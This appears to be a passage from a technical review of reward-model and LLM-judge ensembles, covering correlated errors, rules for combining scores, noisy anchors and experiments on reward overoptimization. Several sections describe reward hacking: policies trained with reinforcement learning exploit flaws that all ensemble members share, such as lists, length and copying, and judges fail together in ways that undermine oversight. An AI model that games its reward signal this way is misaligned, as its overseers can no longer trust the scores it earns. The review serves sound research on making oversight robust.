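For example, two members might both score a long answer 6 and a short answer 4. Those scores may be exactly right, or both answers may deserve a 5 and the members share a bias toward length, or the short answer may deserve the 6 and the long one the 4. The members' scores are the same in all three cases, so a developer can't use them alone, or anything computed from them, such as their correlations, to tell which case is true or even which answer is better.

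A method can get around this by assuming something about the structure of the errors or by bringing in outside information. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) takes the first approach. One version of its method assumes that a few independent hidden factors, one of them quality, drive the judges' scores, and that these factors affect the judges in clearly different patterns. The correlations between judges are then enough to separate the factors but not to identify which one is quality, so the method usually picks the factor with the strongest influence across the judges. Across 12 benchmarks, the paper's methods reduced error by up to 26.8% compared with other ways of combining scores. A preference for length would break the assumption about patterns if it affected every judge in the same way as quality, and it could be mistaken for quality if it affected them more strongly. For such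 cases, Zhao and colleagues suggest checking against a small set of human ratings.

### Checking against one anchor or two

Human ratings, like known correct answers, can serve as an anchor, but anchors have errors too. Suppose an anchor's score is q + η, where η is noise with variance τ² that is unrelated to the members' errors. A developer who subtracts the anchor's score from each member's score gets eⱼ − η. Every member's apparent error then contains the same −η, which looks just like a shared error.

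Afrin and Shihab show that measuring judges' errors against a noisy anchor adds the noise variance, τ², to every variance and covariance but leaves disagreement unchanged. In the four-member example with σ² = 1, an anchor with τ² = 0.5 raises the apparent correlation from 0.5 to 0.67 and lowers the apparent effective number of members from 1.6 to 1.33. Some of the measured correlation among judges may therefore come from noise in the reference labels. The effect can be small. When Hossain and colleagues randomly flipped up to 10% of their reference labels, the average correlation rose only from 0.208 to 0.226.

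A second anchor can remove the artifact. Let the anchors report q + η₁ and q + η₂. Multiply the ensemble's apparent error against the first by its apparent error against the second, and average over many outputs:

average of (ē − η₁)(ē − η₂) = v

Multiplying out gives ē², whose average is v, plus the products ēη₁, ēη₂ and η₁η₂. These products each average zero if each anchor's errors average zero and are uncorrelated with the ensemble's errors and with the other anchor's. Constants that depend only on the prompt would also distort the result, so Afrin and Shihab's practical version cancels them by taking the difference between two answers to the same prompt.

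In the simulation of four members with ρ = 0.5, the true value of v was 0.625. As the noise variance rose from 0 to 1, the estimate from one anchor rose from 0.621 to 1.626, while the estimate from two anchors stayed between 0.621 and 0.623. This confirms the algebra, but the simulated anchors were independent by design.

Real anchors may share errors with each other or with the members. If two anchors share an error that the members do not have, its variance remains in the estimate and the ensemble looks worse than it is. An anchor that shares the members' own error is more dangerous because it hides that error. If both anchors overrated long answers exactly as the four members do, c would cancel and the estimate would be 0.125 instead of 0.625, making the members look fully independent.

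Afrin and Shihab therefore recommend anchors that work in different ways, such as a program that checks answers and a judge from outside the ensemble. They also compared two reward models from different families as possible anchors. The two models' rankings correlated at 0.42 on math problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where at least one must have been a poor guide to quality. The variance is also hard to estimate precisely. On a math task with 80 pairs of answers, their typical estimate was 0.017, but a guaranteed upper limit required adding about 0.61 for sampling error. Reducing that allowance to the size of the estimate would take around 100,000 pairs.

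### What a correlated ensemble still gains

None of this makes averaging useless. Compared with a single member, an ensemble reduces the error variance by

(1 − ρ)(1 − 1/J)σ²

With ρ = 0.1, averaging ten members removes 81% of the variance, and even with ρ = 0.5, averaging four removes 37.5%. Because the reduction is proportional to 1 − 1/J, four members achieve three-quarters of the largest possible reduction, whatever the correlation. The ceiling on the effective number is a reason to stop adding similar members, but a small ensemble still has less variance than a single member.

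Afrin and Shihab saw a gain of this size with real reward models. Four models from three families had an effective number of only about 1.5, yet the variance of their mean error was nearly 40% lower than that of the single comparison model. Errors were measured against another reward model, the anchor. If the anchor's noise was unrelated to the members' errors, it inflated both variances by the same amount, and the true percentage reduction was larger.

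Some individual error is also easy to remove. A language-model judge can give different scores to the same answer on repeated calls. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026), averaging eight calls instead of one cut the share of tied comparisons from 20.4% to 4.5%, and three calls gave about 70% of the improvement. Repeated calls don't reduce a judge's lasting biases, so reducing those requires different judges. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.07 between the errors of leading companies' judges and those of smaller open-weight ones. An ensemble with that average correlation would be equivalent to at most about 14 independent judges.

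### When the optimizer looks for shared failures

This reply is weak because researchers usually measure ρ on ordinary outputs, while optimization favors high-scoring ones. Outputs with high mean scores tend to have large shared errors, because a shared error reaches the mean in full while an individual error is divided by J. If the errors are normally distributed, the shared error is expected to make up a fraction Var(c)/v of any given mean error. This fraction is 80% in the four-member example, compared with 50% for a single member. Under the same assumptions, choosing outputs by their mean score does not change how much the members disagree about them, so a developer monitoring disagreement would not detect the large shared errors.

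Rare shared errors are especially easy to miss. Suppose ten members have unrelated individual errors of variance 1, and on 1% of outputs all ten also overrate the answer by 3 points. The average correlation between members' errors is only 0.08, and the effective number of members is still 5.8. A test on 50 ordinary outputs would probably include none of the overrated answers. But a developer who draws 100 candidates and keeps the one with the highest mean score has a 63% chance of drawing at least one overrated answer. If true quality has a standard deviation of 1 point, a single overrated candidate will have the highest mean score more often than not.

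Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that with three or more models, the correlations between pairs do not determine how often all the models fail together. For example, suppose three models are each wrong half the time, with no correlation between any two. If they are fully independent, all three are wrong on one question in eight. But if the number of wrong models is always odd, with the four possible patterns equally likely, each model is still wrong half the time and every pair is still uncorrelated, yet all three are wrong on one question in four. If the number is always even, again with four equally likely patterns, all three are never wrong together.

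Chen also tested how well pairwise correlations predict how often all the models fail together. All 67 models in the study failed on the same 17 of 330 math problems (5.2%), while a standard statistical model fitted to the correlations predicted about 2%. The prediction was accurate for pairs of models and got steadily worse as the pool grew. Seventeen problems is a small number, and Chen's 90% interval for the ratio of actual to predicted failures runs from 1.7 to 3.4. The models were also answering questions, not scoring answers. The harmful case for a reward ensemble is narrower, because its members must all overrate the same output.

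Correlation can fall as an ensemble becomes less reliable. Hossain and colleagues reversed the reference labels on up to 20% of their answer pairs. They chose pairs in which the answer labeled worse already had strong support from judges biased by answer order. The majority was wrong on nearly all reversed pairs, yet the average correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0. This can happen when one group of judges fails together and the others do not, because the differences between the groups offset the similarity within the failing group. The experiment shows that the measure can mislead, but not how often it does so without deliberate label reversals.

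Errors among the highest-scoring outputs also depend on which model wrote them. In *Whether or Where?* (2026), one reward model chose among up to 32 programs. By 32 candidates, performance had fallen 0.178 below its peak when Claude 3 Haiku wrote the programs and 0.011 when Llama 3 8B wrote them. Like fitted weights, correlations measured on the starting model's outputs may therefore not hold after training. Chen recommends counting joint failures directly instead of inferring them from correlations. For a reward ensemble, that would mean checking the highest-scoring outputs against an anchor.

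## The case for cautious or unequal weighting, and how it compares with the mean

When every member of an ensemble overrates the same output, no rule for combining their scores will catch the error. But the choice of rule matters for errors that only one or two members make.

### The rules and a worked example

The median is the middle score, or the average of the middle two when J is even. It doesn't depend on how extreme the outer scores are, so with five members, an exploit gets too high a median only if at least three of them score it too highly.

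The minimum is the lowest score any member gives, so an exploit works only if every member scores it too highly. Coste and colleagues call training on this score "worst-case optimization". It has no settings to tune, but they warn that this much caution can reduce performance.

The mean minus a disagreement penalty treats a wide spread of scores as a warning:

mean − λ × (variance of the members' scores)

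The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. Afrin and Shihab subtract λ times the standard deviation instead, which penalizes a single extreme score less heavily.

Inverse-covariance weights are the minimum-variance weights from forecasting, with the covariance matrix Σ estimated from the members' errors on labeled outputs. Members that are noisy or share other members' errors get less weight. The weights are the same for every output, so unlike the other rules, this one doesn't adjust when a single score looks suspicious.

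Suppose five members score an exploit −1, −1, −1, −1 and 6, and score an honest answer 0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.0. The table also includes an exploit that all five score 2, and a good answer that four score 1 and one wrongly scores −2.

| Rule | Exploit that fools one member | Honest answer | Exploit that fools all five | Good answer that one member underrates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.4 |
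| Median | −1 | 0.2 | 2 | 1 |
| Minimum | −1 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Mean − 0.5 × variance | −3.52 | 0.19 | 2 | −0.32 |

Unlike the three cautious rules, the mean ranks the first exploit above the honest answer. The penalty doesn't need careful tuning here, since any λ above about 0.026 is enough. Inverse-covariance weights would help only if past data had shown the fifth member to be unreliable. If the other four members are weighted equally, the honest answer wins when the fifth member's weight is below about 0.17, compared with 0.2 under the mean.

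Every rule accepts the exploit that all five members overrate. Caution has a drawback in the last column, where the minimum and the penalty both rank the good answer below the honest one because a single member underrated it. The median handles both kinds of individual mistake, but it fails once three members make the same one.

Cautious rules are also less accurate than the mean when no member makes extreme errors. If five members have independent, normally distributed errors of variance 1, the error variance is 0.20 for the mean, 0.29 for the median and 0.45 for the minimum. (The minimum also underestimates on average, but by the same amount for every answer, so this doesn't affect the ranking.) If half of each member's error variance is shared, the figures become 0.60, 0.64 and 0.72. The mean is therefore better when errors are moderate, though not by much if they are strongly correlated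 across members, while the cautious rules are better when single members occasionally make very large errors.

Like the minimum, the penalty depends on the arbitrary constants in Bradley–Terry scores, because adding a constant to one member's scores changes the variance by a different amount for each answer.

### The founding experiment

Coste and colleagues were the first to test ensembles against overoptimization in language models trained on human preferences. Their models were small even for 2023. The model that wrote the answers had 1.4 billion parameters, and most experiments used reward models with 44 million. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters labeled the better of two answers to each of 46,000 instructions. They trained one set of five reward models on these labels and another on a copy with 25% of the labels flipped, varying only the seed within each set. They compared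 the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty.

The best-of-K experiments used up to 12,500 candidates for each of 1,000 prompts, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8.4, and took roughly 700 GPU-hours. With clean labels, the ensemble rules ended with gold scores up to 30% higher than the single reward models' average, and the mean did not overoptimize. With flipped labels, the improvement was as much as 75%, but the gold score eventually declined under the mean, though not under the minimum or the variance penalty.

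Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced it but did not prevent it. Adding a small KL penalty (β = 0.01) prevented it without noticeably lowering the gold score. A single reward model needed β = 0.2 to avoid overoptimization, which lowered its final score considerably. With flipped labels, the mean did best at β = 0.1, ten times the value that worked for the cautious rules.

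The members' disagreement during training suggests why the mean did worse. With flipped labels, the variance among members grew about 2.5-fold when the model trained on their mean, but only by about 20% with the variance penalty. The smaller increase is partly a direct result of the penalty, so it doesn't by itself show that the answers were better. The growth under the mean is more informative because it indicates that training moved toward answers that some members rated much higher than others did.

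Flipped labels also made the five members disagree more before any optimization, even though all of them had learned from the same wrong labels. A plausible reason is that chance factors, such as the order of the examples, affect the fit more when the data are noisy. If so, the members would have made many errors that the others didn't share, which cautious rules can catch.

Other checks supported the result. Most reasonable values of λ worked. Ensembles of four did noticeably better than ensembles of three, and a fifth member usually added little. The minimum and the penalty still helped when the reward models had 1.3 billion parameters, nearly as many as the model in training. However, like Gao and colleagues' experiment, this one used a gold model in place of people.

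### An audit with different judges

Afrin and Shihab compared the rules on a fixed set of answers. A language model with 360 million parameters wrote 32 answers to each of 320 grade-school math problems. Five reward models scored every answer: three versions of DeBERTa, one model built on Gemma and one built on Mistral. They tested all 31 possible panels of these reward models. They used 120 problems to fit the rules, 80 to estimate error variances and 120 for the final test, where an answer counted as good if its final number was correct.

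With all five judges and 32 candidates, the mean picked a correct answer for 12 of the 120 test problems. The minimum, the disagreement penalty and the covariance weights each did so for 13, and the best single judge, chosen on separate data, for 9. A perfect selector would have done so for 44. The three rules that beat the mean did so by one problem, or 0.008 in accuracy, with a 95% interval from −0.017 to 0.042.

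No rule clearly beat the mean, but the test could easily have missed a useful improvement. The upper end of the interval is five more correct answers than the mean's 12, a gain of about 40%. Detecting a difference of 0.008 would take roughly 1,500 problems. The audit also covered only one task, and the model writing the answers was so weak that only 3% were correct.

The evidence that using several judges helps is stronger. All five together beat the average single judge by 0.028, with an interval from 0.003 to 0.058. They also reduced overstatement, the gap between an answer's score and its quality, by 0.107 on a scale that removes differences between problems. Every alternative to the mean except covariance weighting increased overstatement. This could be because rules such as the minimum are noisier, and the highest of 32 noisy scores tends to be too high.

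### Two further tests under reinforcement learning

Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, largely followed Coste and colleagues' reinforcement learning setup but used a 1.1-billion-parameter model and human labels. They trained four reward models with different seeds and combined them by the mean, the minimum or the variance penalty. They then used GPT-4.1 nano to compare the language models trained on these ensembles with two trained on their own kind of reward model.

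Against the weaker of the two opponents, the model trained on the mean won 17.1% of comparisons and lost 11.8%. The model trained on the variance penalty won 9.6% and lost 16.5%, and the one trained on the minimum won 9.6% and lost 27.0%. The order was the same against the stronger opponent. These comparisons are indirect, and most ended in ties. Still, the mean did best with four ensemble members that differed only by seed and the same small KL penalty of 0.01, conditions close to those in which Coste and colleagues had found it weakest. Eisenstein and colleagues also found the mean at or near the top.

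*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) tested an ensemble with the variance penalty against a single reward model. The ensemble combined three smaller reward models so that its total size would be comparable. On summarization, the ensemble did worse with all four language models. The smallest language model's summaries beat human-written ones in 6.1% of comparisons after training with the ensemble, 21.0% after training with the single reward model, and 15.7% before training. On following general instructions, the ensemble did better, by 38.3% to 26.9% with one language model and 46.9% to 42.3% with another.

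The two language models trained on instructions started at 37.8% and 47.9%, so the ensemble mostly preserved their existing quality. The smaller members may explain some of the losses on summarization, but larger members did not improve the result with the smallest language model. Ono and colleagues did not test a plain mean, so the losses could come from the penalty, the weaker members or both.

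### Weights learned from known answers

The case for unequal weights is strongest when some members are much better than others. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, combine models in a weighted opinion pool. The pool multiplies the probabilities that the models give an answer, each raised to the power of its weight:

π(y|x) ∝ p₁(y|x)^w₁ × p₂(y|x)^w₂ × … × pₘ(y|x)^wₘ

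This is equivalent to using the weighted sum of the log probabilities as a reward. The weights need not sum to 1. Doubling them all leaves the ranking of answers unchanged but concentrates more probability on the highest-ranked ones. If a model has a negative weight, the answers it assigns higher probability receive a lower reward.

Wang and colleagues choose the weights using 200 problems with known answers. They sample candidate solutions and adjust the weights in small steps to raise the expected number of correct choices. In one test, they paired a model that answers questions about images with an artificial reward that was right at a chosen rate. The method relied on the reward when it was accurate and gave it a negative weight when it was right less than about 40% of the time. The method still gained accuracy with the negative weight, because the reward's approval had become evidence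 that an answer was wrong. The median and the minimum cannot do this, since they use no record of which members have been right.

They also tested four small language models on grade-school math. One model generated up to 200 solutions per problem, and they chose among these using the probability each of the four models assigned to each solution. The table gives the percentage of correct choices on 1,119 other problems, averaged over different numbers of candidates. In the equal-weight version, every weight is 1. Under their selection formula, this leaves out the generating model's own score, since the candidates already reflect that model's probabilities. The "best simple rule" is the most accurate of the rules that use either one model's score or the plain sum of all four.

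| Model writing the solutions | No selection | Equal weights | Inverse covariance | Learned weights | Best simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7 | 55.5 | 43.4 | 62.8 | 59.4 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1 | 56.0 | 62.9 | 66.0 | 63.2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6 | 71.6 | 76.2 | 76.9 | 75.5 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5 | 84.3 | 83.7 | 84.3 | 84.5 |

Learned weights beat equal weights by 5 to 10 points for three of the four writers. Most of that advantage disappears against the best simple rule, which they beat by 3.4, 2.8 and 1.4 points. In the first two rows, most of the weight went to Phi-3.5-mini, by far the strongest model. When Phi-3.5-mini was also the writer, the learned weights were close to equal and brought no improvement. These results fit Qian and colleagues' point that a simple average of forecasts does badly when it mixes one good source with several poor ones.

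The inverse-covariance column shows how fitted weights can fail. Wang and colleagues used Σ⁻¹μ, where μ is the average margin by which each model favors correct solutions over incorrect ones, and Σ is the covariance of those margins. With solutions from Gemma-3-1B, some combination of the four models' scores hardly varied. Inverting Σ turns a very small variance into a very large weight, so small errors in the estimate had large effects. These weights did slightly worse than no selection. Ignoring the correlations gave 47.1%, still well below equal weights.

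These experiments used language models' probabilities rather than reward models, and every problem had one correct answer. The candidates for calibration and testing came from the same unchanged model, so the experiments did not test whether the weights would still suit the model after reinforcement learning changed it.

CARE, Zhao, Shin and colleagues' method for estimating quality without labels, picked a correct answer for 11 of the 120 problems in Afrin and Shihab's audit, while taking the mean did so for 12. That difference is too small to rank the two methods. With five judges, three of them from one family, CARE also had few distinct patterns to work with, and it could not run on panels with fewer than three judges.

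### Caution without disagreement

Another kind of caution uses a single proxy reward, so it does not rely on disagreement between members. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) assume only that the proxy has a correlation of r with the true reward on the starting model's outputs. They then train for the least favorable true reward that fits this assumption.

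Rescale both rewards to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on those outputs. The true reward is then

r × proxy + √(1 − r²) × u

where u has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, is uncorrelated with the proxy, and is otherwise unknown. Training makes some outputs more probable and others less. In the worst case, u is low exactly where the probability has gone up. If m is the proxy's average after training, the average true reward is at least

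r·m − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − m²)

Here χ² measures how far the model has moved. It is the variance, over the starting model's outputs, of the ratio of each output's new probability to its old one. The starting model's average is 0, so the model has certainly improved if this expression is positive, which happens when m² is greater than (1 − r²)χ².

The guarantee may hold for only a few candidates. For best-of-K with normally distributed proxy scores and few repeated outputs, χ² is K²/(2K − 1) − 1. At r = 0.4, the value Liu and colleagues chose for their language-model experiment, improvement is guaranteed with three candidates but not with four. Averaging can extend the guarantee to more candidates by raising r. If q has a variance of 1 and a single member adds unrelated noise of variance 1, r is 0.71. Averaging four such members whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 raises r to 0.78, which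 increases the largest K with a guaranteed improvement from 12 to 19.

This method penalizes movement away from the starting model whether or not the members agree, so unlike the disagreement penalty, it can limit the damage from errors that every member shares. Like a KL penalty, it also limits the model's movement where the proxy is right. It requires a value for r, which can't be determined from the members' scores. Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result.

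In the language-model experiment, the proxy was a model with 70 million parameters and the true reward came from one with 8 billion. Liu and colleagues report that a reward ensemble improved the true reward only slightly over the starting model and had a lower worst-case reward than their method. The second result is unsurprising, since their method maximizes the worst case directly. They add that an ensemble could supply the proxy for their method. Testing that combination would be more useful than comparing the two as alternatives.

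Ono and colleagues also look for unreliable scores without an ensemble. For each answer, they calculate the smallest change to the reward model's last layer that would move the answer's score from above the average for its prompt to below it, or the reverse. If a small change is enough, the answer gets less influence on training, and sometimes a negative influence. With the smallest language model in their summarization test, this raised the win rate from 21.0% to 60.0%. With another model, it made no real difference (66.0% against 66.9%). The method considers only changes to the last layer, so it can miss errors in the features that the rest of the reward model computes.

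### Averaging parameters instead of scores

Running five reward models takes about five times as much compute as running one. WARM, which Ramé and colleagues introduced in 2024, avoids this by averaging the parameters of several reward models to make a single model. If the models' parameters are close together, the merged model's score is nearly the mean of their scores, because small changes in the parameters change the score almost proportionally.

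Parameter averaging requires ensemble members with the same design and, in practice, the same pretrained starting model. Networks with different designs have no matching parameters to average. Networks with the same design but different random starting values can store the same feature in different places, and averaging them would then mix unrelated numbers. Parameter averaging therefore can't combine reward models from different model families, or a reward model with a program that checks answers.

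Fu and Xue build the similar members inside one network. They start with a model already trained to follow instructions and make eight copies, called experts, of certain layers. One expert is always active and has a weight of 0.75. The other seven share the remaining 0.25, and only some of them are active for each piece of text. After training the model on human preferences, Fu and Xue merge all eight experts into ordinary layers, using 1,000 preference pairs to set the weights of the seven that share the 0.25.

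The merged model ran as fast as a single reward model, whereas an ensemble of four took four times as long. With four or six of the seven experts active during training, it generally produced higher gold scores than the mean, the minimum, the variance penalty or a version of WARM that merged three models. The gold score still fell after its peak. The result depended on the weight of the always-active expert. At 0.1, the proxy score rose late in training while the gold score fell. The design changed how the reward model learned as well as how its parts were combined, so the improvement can't all be credited to averaging parameters.

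### What could explain the conflict

The most obvious difference between Coste and colleagues' best-of-K experiment and the audit is optimization pressure. Choosing among 32 candidates, as the audit did, corresponds to a KL divergence of at most 2.5, compared with 8.4 for the 12,500 candidates in Coste and colleagues' experiment. An error that one member makes on one answer in a thousand would be absent from most sets of 32 but present in nearly every set of 12,500. The audit may therefore have used too few candidates to reveal the mean's weakness.

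The members' errors probably also differed between the two studies. Coste and colleagues found a problem with the mean in best-of-K only after flipping labels, which also increased disagreement among the members. The audit's judges were trained on their developers' own data, but all of them learned general preferences rather than how to check arithmetic. If they tended to give high scores to the same wrong solutions, no rule for combining their scores could have done much better than another.

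Fu and Xue used reinforcement learning and ensemble members that differed only by seed, so these two explanations don't account for their result. Their human labels were probably noisy too, but unlike random flips, human mistakes can give all the members the same bias, which caution won't remove.

Tuning could also matter. For best-of-K, Coste and colleagues reported results for the best-performing λ, and in their main reinforcement learning comparison they gave each method its best KL penalty. Afrin and Shihab chose λ without looking at the test problems. Since most values of λ worked for Coste and colleagues, tuning probably explains less than the other differences do.

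A decisive experiment would vary these conditions one at a time. It would compare five reward models that differ only by seed with five from different families, training each group once on clean labels and once on randomly flipped ones. All the rules would choose from the same K candidates, with K ranging from 2 to more than 10,000, and λ and any fitted weights would be set on separate data. The test would need a few thousand problems with checkable answers and a model that solves perhaps a third of them. A second stage would repeat the comparison under reinforcement learning with several training seeds, because a model in training can produce answers that the original model would almost never produce.

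If individual errors are the main problem, the cautious rules should outperform the mean as K grows, especially with flipped labels. If shared errors dominate, all the rules should decline together. Researchers could check which kind of error dominates in data they already have by counting how many members overrated each wrong answer that the mean selected.

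## Whether dissimilar reward signals make different mistakes

The members of a reward ensemble make somewhat different mistakes when they share less of their training, but their mistakes often differ less than you would expect from their origins. Most of the evidence comes from ordinary outputs, and researchers know much less about the outputs that optimization produces.

### Changing the seed

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, built ensembles from a single pretrained language model. They gave each member a randomly initialized output layer and trained it on a different random half of the comparisons between summaries. If the members made different mistakes, they should have disagreed most on the comparisons that were most useful for training. Gleave and Irving therefore used disagreement to choose 4,096 training comparisons, but the resulting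 reward models were no more accurate than models trained on randomly chosen ones.

Gleave and Irving then checked directly whether disagreement tracked error. They treated a reward model trained on all the human labels as the truth and calculated each ensemble's error on every comparison. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was at most 0.36. It rose modestly with more members, so small ensembles may explain part of the weakness. But Gleave and Irving suspected that the main cause was the shared pretraining, because members that start from one model stay similar to it and to each other. This is consistent with *RewardUQ* (2026), a later comparison of methods for estimating reward models' uncertainty, which found that model size and initialization affected performance most.

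Eisenstein and colleagues tested this suspicion with 25 reward models for each task and size, trained from five pretraining runs. The models had 220 million, 770 million or 3 billion parameters. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and summarizing documents without contradicting them. The 25 models in each set were almost equally accurate on new examples similar to their training data. At the largest size, accuracy on Reddit summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points.

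The models differed more when used to select outputs. Given the same 16 candidates, two models from different pretraining runs selected different outputs more than half the time, both for Reddit summaries and for assistant answers. Models from the same pretraining run as the selecting model scored the selected outputs higher than models from other runs did, and this gap also appeared with larger models. Some of the overrating therefore came from pretraining, and a second model fine-tuned from the same pretrained model would have shared it.

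Eisenstein and colleagues then combined five reward models at a time and selected the best of up to 64 summaries. A larger reward model compared the selected summaries with the starting model's. With the largest members and the mean as the combination rule, the win rates were:

| Reward signal | Win rate on Reddit summaries |
|---|---|
| Single reward model, on average | 85.3% |
| Five members with different fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% |
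| Five members with different pretraining seeds | 90% |

Ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning seed gained 2 points over a single model, while those whose members also differed in pretraining seed gained 4.7. The larger reward model was trained on the same human comparisons as the ensemble members, so the researchers also used PaLM 2, a language model not trained on those comparisons. PaLM 2 rated both kinds of ensemble above single models for summaries and assistant answers. The advantage of different pretraining over different fine-tuning was statistically significant only for summaries.

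Reinforcement learning produced clearer overoptimization. The larger reward model's score fell most often when training used a single reward model, and it also fell in many cases when training used an ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning. When the members had different pretraining, the score fell only for members of the smallest size. PaLM 2 detected more declines than the larger reward model did. This is a sign of shared error, since the larger reward model was trained on the same comparisons as the ensemble and missed some of the declines.

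Disagreement between reward models also grew during training. Every 2,000 steps, the researchers sampled five summaries for each post and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. The rank correlation fell most under a weak KL penalty and was lower for pairs with different pretraining.

This fits the idea that the members make different mistakes, but it doesn't prove that their errors became less correlated. Suppose q and each member's error have a variance of 1, and the errors have a correlation of 0.5. Two members' scores then have a correlation of 0.75. If training makes the outputs more alike in quality and the variance of q falls to 0.5, the correlation between scores falls to 0.67, even though the correlation between errors is still 0.5.

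### Exploits that every member shared

Some exploits remained even when the ensemble members had different pretraining. Eisenstein and colleagues examined outputs after reinforcement learning and found five features that had moved far from their levels in the human comparisons. The changes appeared whether they trained on one member's reward or on the mean reward of all five members.

About 8% of the assistant answers in the human comparisons were lists, but the share rose to roughly 50% after training on the ensemble, and also after training on three of its five members separately. Reddit summaries doubled in length, and so did the text they shared with the original post. Summaries trained for factual consistency became shorter and dropped numbers.

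The human comparisons gave little reason for changes this large. People preferred slightly longer summaries and slightly more copying. Lists were about as common in the answers people preferred as in those they rejected.

The factual summaries are somewhat different. A short summary with no numbers contains fewer claims that could be wrong, so the members may have rated its consistency correctly, but they rewarded nothing else a reader wants. This may also be why ensembles helped little on this task, and why it hardly mattered which seeds differed.

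Eisenstein and colleagues attribute the shared exploits to how reward models extrapolate. Ensembles tend to show uncertainty about close decisions among familiar examples, but they underestimate it far from the training data. Reinforcement learning can move outputs into regions where all the members are wrong in the same direction.

Suppose the training summaries have one to three sentences, and readers slightly prefer the longer ones. One reward model learns to add 0.10 points per sentence and another learns to add 0.12. On a three-sentence summary, they differ by 0.06 points. On a rambling ten-sentence summary, they add 1.0 and 1.2 points for length, when a reader would take points away. The gap has grown to 0.2 points, but both scores are much too high, so reward models can disagree more and still share an exploit.

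### Members from different families

Eisenstein and colleagues' pretraining runs used the same model design and text source, whereas Kohli's nine judges came from seven model families, including OpenAI's, Anthropic's, Google's and DeepSeek's. On 1,000 pairs of sentences, the correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.391 and ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. By the effective-number formula, the panel was equivalent to 2.18 independent judges, and adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise this above about 2.6.

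All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs. Kohli calculates that this would have happened less than once if the judges had been independent. The majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge.

The human annotators whose majority set the right label disagreed on many of the pairs, so some of the 51 labels may be debatable. But ambiguity explains little of the panel's poor result. Even after Kohli allowed for this disagreement, independent judges should have reached about 94%. The judges also shared a bias toward seeing contradictions. "Contradiction" made up about half of the wrong verdicts on the pairs that all nine missed, although it was the right label for only 16.5% of pairs overall. On RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two answers, the panel was equivalent to 2.0 independent judges, so the problem isn't limited to classifying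 sentences.

Kohli's results don't show how much worse a panel from one family would have been. Chen compared errors within and across families, using 15 models from nine providers, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The average correlation between models' errors was 0.528 within families and 0.459 across them on a mixture of tests, and 0.402 and 0.380 on a harder test. For a group of four models, choosing different families instead of one would raise the effective number of independent models from 1.55 to 1.68 on the mixture and from 1.81 to 1.87 on the harder test.

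Combining different models can work better than sampling one model repeatedly. Chen compared three answers from the best model with answers from three different models of similar accuracy. The errors had a correlation of 0.80 for the repeated answers and 0.42 for the different models, and the mixed group was 2.7 percentage points more accurate on average. Similar accuracy was important, because across all 455 possible groups of three from the 15 models, including those with dissimilar accuracy, a majority vote on the harder test was on average 10 points less accurate than the group's best member.

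Multiple-choice tests may understate how often models fail together, since a weak model can guess correctly. Chen gave the same 79 graduate-level science questions to a group of models with and without multiple-choice options. All the models were wrong on 10 questions without the options, and on none with them. It is unclear which format better predicts how often judges fail together, since judges read free text but often choose between only two verdicts.

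There is less evidence for reward models that give numerical scores. Afrin and Shihab used four reward models from three families, which were equivalent to about 1.5 independent models. But their experiment could not show whether mixing families had helped, because both of the two-member groups they tested came from one family.

### More accurate models make more similar mistakes

Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.07 between leading companies' judges and smaller open-weight ones, which looks much more promising. But the smaller judges were also far less accurate, and two large studies suggest that this partly explains the low correlation.

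Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. They used data from two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and the other with 71. On the leaderboard with 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On the leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Random choice is a weak baseline, though, because some wrong options are more tempting than others.

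Two models agreed on wrong answers more often when they came from the same company or were both accurate. On the smaller leaderboard, agreement was about 2 percentage points higher for models from the same company and about 13 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On the larger leaderboard, the same increase in accuracy added 5 points, sharing a company added 7, and sharing a basic design added 8. Models from different companies can also make the same mistakes. When one model from Google and one from the company Writer were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related.

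They also asked 20 models to rate how well résumés matched job descriptions, which is closer to what a reward signal does, and compared a sample of the ratings with human ones. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the errors had a correlation of about 0.65. If this held for every pair, averaging any number of models would reduce the error variance no more than averaging about 1.5 independent ones. The true correlation is probably lower, because noise in the human ratings shows up as error shared by both models.

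Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that adjusts for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance alone. Their measure therefore takes the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

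If the two models were both right or both wrong on 91% of questions, the result would be 0.5. The full version also counts different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probability each model gives to every option. Among 130 models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when the researchers compared only models from different developers. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, and question difficulty explained little of the trend.

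Averaging may therefore help a panel of the strongest available judges less than one would expect from judges made by different companies. The panel can still be the better choice, as it was in Hossain and colleagues' comparison, because its judges are individually more accurate.

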